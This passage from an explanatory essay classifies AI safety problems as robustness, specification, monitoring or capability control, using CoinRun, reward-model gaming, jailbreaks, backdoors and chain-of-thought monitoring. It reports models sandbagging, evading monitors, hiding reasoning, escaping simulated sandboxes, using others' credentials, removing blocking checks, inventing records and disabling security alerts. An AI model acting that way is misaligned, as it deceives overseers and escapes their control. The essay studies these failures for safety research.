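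The lava world does not seem to me to support this, because the bridge was moved only in the test, so neither agent could learn from it. Training corrects a lack of robustness when the difficulty comes up in training, but the worst surprises do not come up there. Hendrycks and colleagues make nearly the same point when they write that there are incentives to make systems partly robust, but not to prepare them for extreme events outside prior experience.

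Another objection is that the specification worlds are unfair, because an agent can't know that the bucket is a cheat and not, say, a clever sprinkler. Leike and colleagues designed them this way deliberately, because real reward functions contain mistakes and they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective, not the letter.

The test is awkward to apply to the hospital because it classifies whole environments rather than single failures. A reward function that counts only the price differs from what the pharmacists want, so the test would class everything that goes wrong there as a specification problem, including payment of the forged invoice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a finer rule in a footnote, which is that when the reward is misspecified, the unwanted behaviour scores well on it. By this rule, leaving out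 the antivenom is a specification failure because it scored well, and paying the forged invoice is a robustness failure because it did not.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known hard case is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues produced it in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that scores points. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level.

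To test what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Agents of this kind have one part that chooses moves and another, the critic, that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its highest estimates came just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

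A success rate on its own would have hidden much of this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, a trained agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that just moved right, choosing at random whether to go up or down, collected it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and also tried it with an invisible coin. The agent scored about the same either way, so it must have been hitting the coin by accident.

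By the gridworlds test, this is a robustness problem, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The fix is also typical of robustness work. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did far better. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough.

Yet an agent that skilfully pursues something other than what its designers intended is misaligned by nearly every definition of alignment. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation "a specific form of robustness failure" in an abstract that begins with the concerns of AI alignment. They can connect it to both robustness and alignment because they compare three objectives, whereas the gridworlds test compares two. Besides the ideal objective (R*) and the design objective (R), they include the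 revealed objective, which best describes what the system actually does and might be called R′.

| How the objectives compare | Name | Gridworlds test |
|---|---|---|
| R differs from R* | Misspecification, or outer misalignment | Specification |
| R matches R*, but the system competently pursues a different R′ | Goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment | Robustness |
| R matches R*, but the system no longer does anything coherent | Capability failure | Robustness |

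Shah and colleagues show the difference between the last two rows with a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed the partner skilfully around every obstacle and kept losing points. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see its score falling.

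Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to draw this line by calculation. For a path τ that an agent takes, they compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if something is pursuing one of a range of possible goals

p_dev(τ), the probability of the path if something is applying a fixed rule from what it sees to what it does

If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is the larger on average, the paper calls the failure goal misgeneralisation. It tests this in a small grid, on paths generated specifically to represent each kind of failure. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralising paths came from something with a goal, and only 0.0674 for the incapable ones. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody could run it on a language model.

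The middle row deserves separate treatment because it is the more dangerous kind of robustness failure. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use all its skill to make things worse, whereas an incompetent agent causes accidents. More varied training also helps only if people know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine a very capable model that has a different goal from the intended one and behaves well in training because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise. In training, it would behave exactly like a model with the right goal, so both would receive the same training score.

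*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two kinds of fault can also occur together. Developers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then misgeneralise that goal. The gridworlds test would classify this case only as a specification problem, and repairing the reward function would leave the misgeneralisation unfixed.

### A flight to the wrong city

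Hendrycks and colleagues place the same phenomenon in two of their four areas, robustness and alignment. Under robustness, they give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination, which they call a competent error. The two works they cite for it are an early version of the CoinRun study, which still used the term "objective robustness", and the work on inner alignment by Hubinger and colleagues. They cite the latter again in their chapter on alignment, where they write that the objective a system pursues may not be the one its developers wrote down, and that this can result in misalignment.

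Whether the booking is an alignment problem depends on what caused it. The developers may have rewarded cheap tickets, so that a cheaper city scored better, which would be misspecification. The assistant may have mistaken Portland, Maine, for Portland, Oregon, which is an ordinary error. Or it may have learned the wrong idea of what its user likes from good examples. Shah and colleagues work through a case like the last one, with flights instead of cities.

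Alice wants an assistant that books flights the way she does. She hates stops, dislikes flying at night and prefers to pay less. We can write her preferences as

value = −1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The assistant doesn't know these numbers. It looks for any set of weights that predicts the choices she made in the past, and happens to find

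value = +1 × cost − 5 × stops + 2 × night

The first three rows below describe one of her past choices in the example from Shah and colleagues. The last two describe a new choice, added here to show what goes wrong.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, Alice took it | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Past, she turned it down | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
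| Past, she turned it down | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| New, cheap by day | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| New, expensive at night | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 11 |

Alice took an expensive night flight because it was the only one without a stop, and the assistant concluded that she enjoys expensive night flights. Both formulas rank that flight first in the past choice. But when the assistant is offered two non-stop flights, it books the one she would like less.

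The gridworlds test can classify this failure in two ways, depending on what counts as R. The developers scored the assistant on how well it predicted Alice's choices. If R is that score, nothing was wrong with R, and the failure is one of robustness. But when the assistant books a flight, it maximises the value it learned. If R is this learned value, it differs from what Alice wants, and the failure is one of specification. The question doesn't come up in the gridworlds because the designers wrote R by hand, so there was only one candidate.

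### When the reward is itself a model

Developers of language models face the same ambiguity on a larger scale. No one can write a formula for a good answer, so developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

An agent can exploit mistakes in the reward model used to train it. Suppose a reward model rates 1,000 possible plans for stocking the pharmacy from 0 to 10. It rates 999 of them correctly, none higher than 9, but gives the last one 10 even though that plan is useless and deserves 0. The model's average error is only 10/1,000, or 0.01 points, but training pushes the agent towards the plan with the highest rating, which is the useless one.

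Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack. The agent has an incentive to find and exploit errors in the reward model, as an attacker does with a malware detector, except that no person needs to intend harm. They want developers to make reward models robust to adversaries and test them regularly for loopholes. They give this advice in their chapter on alignment, under "proxy gaming".

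The classification is different for each of the two models. The agent's failure is one of specification, because it followed a reward that was wrong. The reward model had a sound objective, to predict what people prefer, but failed at it on an unusual input, so its failure is one of robustness. It seems most useful to say that the whole system is misaligned because one of its parts is not robust, since developers then know which part to work on.

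Leike and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that the specification problem would disappear if a reward model could learn the true performance function, but warned that agents might still game a reward model that was slightly wrong where it had seen too little feedback. Their argument for giving robustness a lower priority doesn't apply here, because it relied on an agent gaining reward by becoming more robust. In this case, the agent gains reward from the reward model's weakness and would lose reward if that weakness were fixed.

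### A chatbot talked out of its rules

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose the hospital has a chatbot for its staff that must not explain how to override the lock on the morphine cabinet. The chatbot refuses when a visitor asks directly, but explains how when the visitor rephrases the request.

This fits the worst-case formula well. The input x is the plain request, the change d is the new wording, and the right answer, a refusal, is the same for both. Loss is 0 on x and 1 on x + d. The developers rewarded refusals and wanted refusals, so the gridworlds test agrees that the failure is one of robustness. Neither, however, settles what went wrong inside the chatbot, and there are at least three possibilities:

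- It was trying to protect the cabinet, and the visitor deceived it about who was asking. On Christiano's definition, which concerns only what a system is trying to do, it was aligned and made a mistake.
- It never had the goal of protecting the cabinet. It had learned to refuse requests that resembled the ones in its training, and this one did not. That is goal misgeneralisation.
- It had the right goal at the start of the conversation and lost it on the way, so that what failed was the goal's stability.

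The last possibility loosely resembles the whisky gridworld, where something in the agent's surroundings changes how the agent behaves from then on. Leike and colleagues count resistance to this as robustness. The whisky changes a known setting in the program, which anyone can look up, but no one has a comparable setting for a chatbot's goals. Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goals through behaviour. On their definition, a system has a goal in a given situation if its behaviour there amounts to doing that task well, whatever is represented inside. A system's goal may then differ from one situation to the next, and "it lost its goal" and "it never had the goal" describe the same facts. Showing a real difference between the two would require evidence from inside the model.

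A failure that takes no persuasion can be just as hard to classify. InstructGPT was an early language model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked outright how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to give an informative answer to anything, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralisation. But the people who rated its answers had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness. They may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the fault was in the specification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

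The two chatbots suggest a rough rule for where to look first. If a system refuses the plain request and gives way only to a disguised one, robustness is the sensible place to start, since the developers evidently got the desired behaviour across for ordinary cases. If it answers the plain request, there was no attack to withstand, and the developers should look at what they rewarded. The rule doesn't show that the first chatbot had the right goal, because a misgeneralised goal would also have produced a refusal of the plain request.

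### Without a performance function

The test is easy to apply in the gridworlds because the researchers wrote R* themselves. Leike and colleagues admit that outside such worlds R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour that designers hope for, and that neither the agent nor the designers have access to it. They also tailored each R* to its own world, so it might not apply to another instance of the same problem. The lack of an explicit R* matters in practice, because a hospital that could write down exactly what it wanted from its drug-ordering agent would use that as the reward and have no specification problem to detect.

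People often don't need the whole function to apply the test. They can see that a boat going round in circles isn't racing, or that a hospital should stock antivenom, without a complete theory of boat racing or pharmacy. They only need to agree that one particular result was bad and then check whether the reward favoured it. The test therefore works for the boat, the coin and the forged invoice. For InstructGPT, the second step can't be completed because the ratings that would show what training favoured were probably inconsistent.

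The test can't get past its first step when people disagree about whether the result was a failure. The agent from the previous section that bought up the region's whole supply of an antibiotic did what its pharmacists asked. Nothing went wrong by their R*, but the reward was misspecified if R* includes the patients of other hospitals. The test can't be used to decide between these versions of R*, because calling the purchase a success or a failure already assumes one of them.

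Some systems have no reward function for the task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a written prompt that told it to work out sums such as j + o − 6, first asking the user for any unknown values. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. The written instruction was correct, since it told the model to give the value once all the variables were known. If the instruction alone is the specification, this was a robustness failure. If the examples are also part of the specification, the specification was incomplete, and a single example without unknowns might have filled the gap.

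## Monitoring, and how it is told apart from alignment

The hospital took a month to notice that its agent had paid a fraudster, because nobody read the log. Monitoring includes more than reading logs, and some of it happens before or after a system runs. *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, distinguishes auditing a system before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. The popular list has no other place for audits and investigations, so its "monitoring" has to cover them too.

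Hendrycks and colleagues put five problems under monitoring: detecting anomalies, stating confidence accurately, giving honest outputs, finding hidden backdoors and discovering unexpected capabilities. Most of these concern what people know about a system. Honesty also concerns how the system behaves, which makes it hard to separate from alignment.

### Anomalies and false alarms

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when something unusual happens, such as a hospital's payment to an account it has never used. Hendrycks and colleagues want the operators of AI systems to learn from nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where early warnings help staff avoid catastrophes. Detectors could also expose misuse, since malicious users have a reason to try new methods. Detectors were still poor in 2021. Those for large images could not reliably identify random noise as anomalous if they had not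 been exposed to noise before.

A useful detector must catch most hazards and seldom raise a false alarm, because staff who keep answering false alarms stop paying attention. This is difficult when harm is rare. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000,000 times and 100 of the runs are harmful. The company's monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

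false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

The monitor classifies about 99% of runs correctly, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company has to pay for nearly 1,700 hours of work to find 95 harmful runs. A better catch rate would barely help, since catching every harmful run would add only five true alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

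The company could instead send every alarm to a second monitor. If this monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it passes on about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. Nearly half the remaining alarms are then real, though the company now misses about ten harmful runs instead of five. But the second monitor doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first, because it then passes on all 10,094 alarms.

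Monitors are now often AI models, which makes their independence a serious worry. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors during training, testing and deployment. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a news report in Brazil's Exame, says AISI has warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

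How much false alarms matter also depends on what an alarm triggers. A company can tolerate 9,999 false alarms if each one only pauses a run for a few seconds while another program checks it, but not if each one wakes an engineer.

### Confidence that matches results

People who supervise a model need to know when to trust it and when to overrule it. The model can help by stating how sure it is, provided that its figures are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

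P(the event happens | the model states p) = p

In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, it should rain on 70% of the days for which a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain. A single day cannot show whether the model is calibrated, so testers have to group many predictions and count how often it rained.

Suppose the hospital's agent states a probability that each invoice is correct, and a clerk later checks 1,000 of them by hand.

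| Stated probability | Invoices | Correct invoices | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| 90% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The agent is overconfident in the middle row. A clerk who believed the stated 90% would expect 15 bad invoices in that group, but there are 30. Once the clerk knows this, the hospital can read "90%" as "80%" without retraining anything.

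Calibration is not enough to make a model's confidence useful. Of the 1,000 invoices, 942 were correct, so an agent that gave every invoice a 94.2% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which ones to check. Calibration can also fail on data unlike the training data, and Hendrycks and colleagues regard calibration on such data as the greater challenge. An agent trained only on genuine invoices might be 99% sure that a forged one is correct.

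### Backdoors and capability evaluations

A model with a backdoor behaves properly in almost every situation, but somebody has taught it to misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. For instance, a facial recognition system might work correctly except that it lets anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building. An attacker can create a backdoor by editing the model's weights or by planting a few doctored images or sentences online, where developers may collect them as training data. The attack happens during training, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness when the model is used.

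Hendrycks and colleagues list backdoors under monitoring, though a backdoor could be mistaken for a robustness problem because an adversary is making the system fail. They do so because the developers first have to find out that the backdoor exists, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. They suggest that researchers plant backdoors on purpose and see whether a detector finds them.

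Abilities that nobody planted can also surprise developers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although they had not trained it specifically for that. Users of another model discovered after its release that its pictures improved markedly if they added "generated by Unreal Engine" to their requests. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed that large research groups screen their models for hazardous abilities.

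Testing what AI systems can do is now a profession. A capability evaluation is a structured test of an ability, such as breaking into a computer network. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Success in an evaluation shows that the system has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the system lacks it, because the testers may not have found the right request, or the model may have deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

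Testing for dangerous abilities can be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on the agents' internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later.

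### Honesty, interpretability and work that people cannot check

The encyclopedia article behind the popular list separates monitoring from alignment, but the research challenges it lists under alignment include honest AI, interpreting and auditing models, and "scalable oversight", which means supervising work that is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. If all of these belong to alignment, monitoring covers little more than alarms.

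| Topic | Hendrycks and colleagues | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Monitoring, and also alignment | Alignment |
| Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model | Monitoring, where it helps to reveal hidden abilities | Alignment |
| Statements that people cannot easily check | Alignment, with help from monitoring | Alignment |

Honesty can reasonably be placed under either monitoring or alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues put it under monitoring because people can supervise a model more easily if it asserts only what it believes. They complain that the language models of the time gave fluent but entirely made-up explanations, and gave different ones when asked again. Their chapter on alignment also mentions honesty, along with friendliness, as a virtue that a chatbot might display. Someone who cares about what a model is trying to do will naturally see deception as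 a fault of alignment, because a model that deceives its users is doing something they do not want.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss hard-to-check statements under alignment, because a model that learns from human approval can earn it with a convincing falsehood. However, they propose that monitoring can help, by having future systems verify these statements.

Other researchers avoid the question by using fewer categories. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, describes two broad ways to make models safe to deploy, alignment and control, and counts detecting misbehaviour as part of control.

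### A criterion by use

It may be easier to classify how people use evidence about a system than to assign whole topics to one subfield. The evidence could be an alarm, a measurement from inside the model or another model's criticism of its work. Using it to inform people is monitoring, while using the same evidence to train the system is alignment.

At the hospital, a program might score each order from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the agent has left out something a ward will need. A pharmacist who reads the score and corrects the order is using it for monitoring. The developers could also put it into the agent's reward:

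reward = −(invoice total) − 10,000 × (omission score)

The program is the same, but it now shapes what the agent learns to pursue, so this use is alignment. Scalable oversight can also serve either purpose. Suppose pharmacists cannot check a 300-page stocking plan themselves, so they ask a second model to list the plan's weak points. They are monitoring if they use the list to decide whether to adopt the plan, but developers who use it to grade plans during training are doing alignment. Interpretability is likewise used for monitoring when researchers look inside a model to find out what it has learned, and for alignment when they train on what they find.

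Calibration is harder to classify. Developers can train a model to state accurate probabilities, and under a literal reading of the criterion this would be alignment. But such training need not change what the model pursues, and its purpose is to give people better information. The same applies to some training for honesty, which Hendrycks and colleagues include under monitoring. The criterion seems to need an exception for training meant only to make a system's reports about itself more accurate. This exception is hard to apply to honesty, because learning not to deceive may well change more than a model's reports.

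A second difficulty is that people who receive a signal may then use it to change the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misaligned behaviour at successive stages of reinforcement learning and using the counts when deciding whether to continue or modify the training. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, was to analyse the insides of models mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

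Suppose, for example, that developers train 1,000 candidate models, 100 of which would misbehave, and their monitor catches 90 of the 100 with no false alarms. If the developers discard those 90, the share of bad models falls from 10% to 10 in 910, or about 1.1%. But running the same monitor again will not help them find the last ten bad models, because it raises no alarm for any of the 910.

Including the alarm in the training reward is riskier than discarding models. Training a system against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the system may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) makes this argument about penalties for cheating. With such training, some of the 90 models that the developers could have caught might go undetected, like the other ten, and the developers would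 see fewer alarms whether or not the models had improved.

The boundary matters in practice because a team has to decide which signals to train on and which to reserve for checking the result. If it calls both uses "alignment work", it may not notice that it has trained on the only signal it could have used as an independent check. Classifying work by topic would not reveal the mistake, since interpretability is the same topic in both uses.

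Some monitors automatically block an agent's action instead of informing a person or training a system. The detection is still monitoring, but the blocking belongs to capability control.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can contain a plan that would be hard to infer from the actions alone. If the hospital's agent wrote "leave out the antivenom, nobody will notice until next year", a pharmacist who read it could see that the omission was deliberate.

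In July 2025, around forty researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI and Google, called chain-of-thought monitoring a new opportunity for safety, but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They recommended that developers use it alongside other methods and consider how their decisions would affect it. The researchers wanted to protect monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

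Early measurements were fairly encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Developers could sometimes get the same performance from a smaller model that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at changing their written reasoning on request. This was reassuring because a model that cannot control its written reasoning will find it hard to keep a plan out of it.

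But nobody had shown that the text was complete. Exame describes an experiment from April 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later objected that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

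The reassurance about control lasted six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its safety overview stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, when reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra followed instructions to alter it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning.

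OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The two findings are compatible, but the first makes the second harder to interpret, because

flags = misaligned acts × share of them that the monitor catches

If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of these acts, Sol would receive 80 flags. Astra could receive 40 flags because it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or because it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%. OpenAI had other evidence that Astra was better aligned, and it found evasion mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the lower number of flags is not enough to establish it.

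The release started a public argument about the model's design. Press reports claimed that Astra used a "looped" architecture, which repeats some of its internal calculations and so can do more computation without producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW (2026) observed that people on both sides had co-written the 2025 position paper.

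By November, OpenAI was predicting further decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling the reasoning that is written. Better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and some architecture changes increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. Neither ability is a direct measure of monitorability. The Russian business magazine Инк notes that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

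AISI's results from December are consistent with this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately estimates that the figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes across a wider range of tasks. The same team had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

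Another AISI experiment tested a monitor that had access only to the models' actions. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its usual safeguards, succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

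Showing the monitor the reasoning does not always help. In another simulation that Exame reports, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the older GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of its violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted.

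### Models that recognise tests

An audit before deployment is useful only if the system behaves in the audit roughly as it will in use. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two early examples of systems that behaved differently when tested. Simulated organisms in an evolution experiment came to "play dead" when they were under observation, and Volkswagen built cars that could get around emissions tests. Language models now often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

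Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models all respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from real programming work. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the obvious fear, that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards. Depending on the model, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

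Much of the gap seems to come from what the models thought the test was measuring. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their materials, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it.

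The sample was only six models from one company, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones, so other models might still behave better when they notice a test. But the result shows that counting how often models mention a test is not enough to correct the score, because the error can go in either direction. The test is still somewhat useful for comparing models, since OpenAI reports that those with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

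OpenAI has responded by trying to make its tests more realistic, observing models in training and everyday use, and giving auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. It also describes an earlier case at the company, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts. It may well have been trying to do what the user wanted, which would make it aligned by Christiano's definition even though it disabled part of the monitoring.

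## Capability control, and how it is told apart from alignment

Capability control is attractive because people can limit what a system does without first finding out what it is trying to do. If a hospital's payment software blocks any sum above $5,000 without a pharmacist's signature, the limit applies whatever the aims of the AI agent using it. The boundary with alignment is harder to draw for some familiar safeguards, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, because they leave the model with all the abilities it had before.

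### Bostrom's two classes

The distinction comes from chapter 9 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which asks how people could keep control of a system far more intelligent than themselves. Motivation selection aims to give the system goals that are good for people. Capability control aims to prevent harm by limiting what the system can do. Bostrom describes four ways to attempt it:

- Boxing confines the system. A physical box might include a metal cage that blocks radio signals, while an informational box restricts what the system can communicate, for instance to answering yes or no.
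- Incentive methods put the system in surroundings where behaving well serves its own goals, almost whatever those goals are.
- Stunting limits the system's internal abilities, for example by running it on slow hardware.
- Tripwires detect an attempted escape or other forbidden act and react automatically, for instance by shutting the system down.

The difference between capability control and motivation selection is clearest when they aim at the same result. A box and "domesticity", one of Bostrom's forms of motivation selection, can both keep a system from acting on the outside world. The box blocks such actions, while domesticity gives the system goals so modest that it has no reason to take them.

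Boxing and stunting limit what a system can do. A tripwire does so once it is triggered, though the detection that triggers it is monitoring. Incentives are harder to classify. If the hospital audits every large payment and tells its agent that one improper payment will lead to its replacement, an agent that wants to keep working has a reason to behave. An agent that doesn't care about replacement has no such reason, and either agent can still send the money. In another incentive, which Bostrom calls anthropic capture, an AI has a reason to behave well because it suspects that it is living in a simulation whose makers will reward good behaviour, even though nobody has restricted it.

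One way to classify a safeguard is to ask whether it would still work if the same system had completely different motives. The payment limit would still work, so it is capability control. The audit might not work, so it isn't capability control in the sense used on the popular list, and it isn't motivation selection either because it leaves the agent's goals unchanged. Bostrom presumably grouped incentives with boxes because people apply both from outside. An incentive also works only if the agent has a suitable motive, which is a good reason to combine the two classes.

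### Motivations and options

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a slightly different distinction, between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options, meaning the courses of action open to it. An AI's options depend on its surroundings as well as its abilities. The hospital's payment limit, for example, removes the agent's option of paying a $40,000 bill on its own, but leaves the agent as skilled as before. Incentives fit this scheme better than they fit Bostrom's, because an incentive such as an audit changes the consequences of an option without removing it.

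Carlsmith's distinction between controlling an AI's options and controlling its motivations also helps show how the two depend on each other. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it chose to. Controlling options reduces the number of these situations, and controlling motivations determines what the AI does in the rest. If people could close off every dangerous option, they wouldn't need to control the AI's motivations to prevent it from going rogue. They could leave those options open if they were certain its motivations were safe.

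People are rarely in either position. They also have trouble testing motives where they matter most, because a realistic test of whether an AI would seize a chance to do serious harm has to offer it what looks like one. Offering a real chance is dangerous, and the AI may notice a fake one. Limits on options are easier to test. The hospital can submit a harmless invoice for $5,001 and see whether the software blocks it.

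### Less ability, less access and a way to stop

Bostrom was writing about a hypothetical superintelligence, but developers use similar methods today. Most of these reduce what a model can do, restrict what it or its users can access, or give people a way to stop it.

| Measure | What it limits | Example at the hospital | Nearest of Bostrom's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Ability | The agent's model never read about making nerve agents | Stunting |
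| Unlearning | Ability | The developers trained the model to forget what it had read | Stunting |
| Permissions | Access | The agent can read the stock database but not edit it | Boxing |
| Isolation | Access | The agent runs on a network that reaches only approved suppliers | Boxing |
| Limited release | Access | Only pharmacists have accounts | None |
| Stopping | Time in which to act | Payments halt if three in a row go to unfamiliar accounts | Tripwires |

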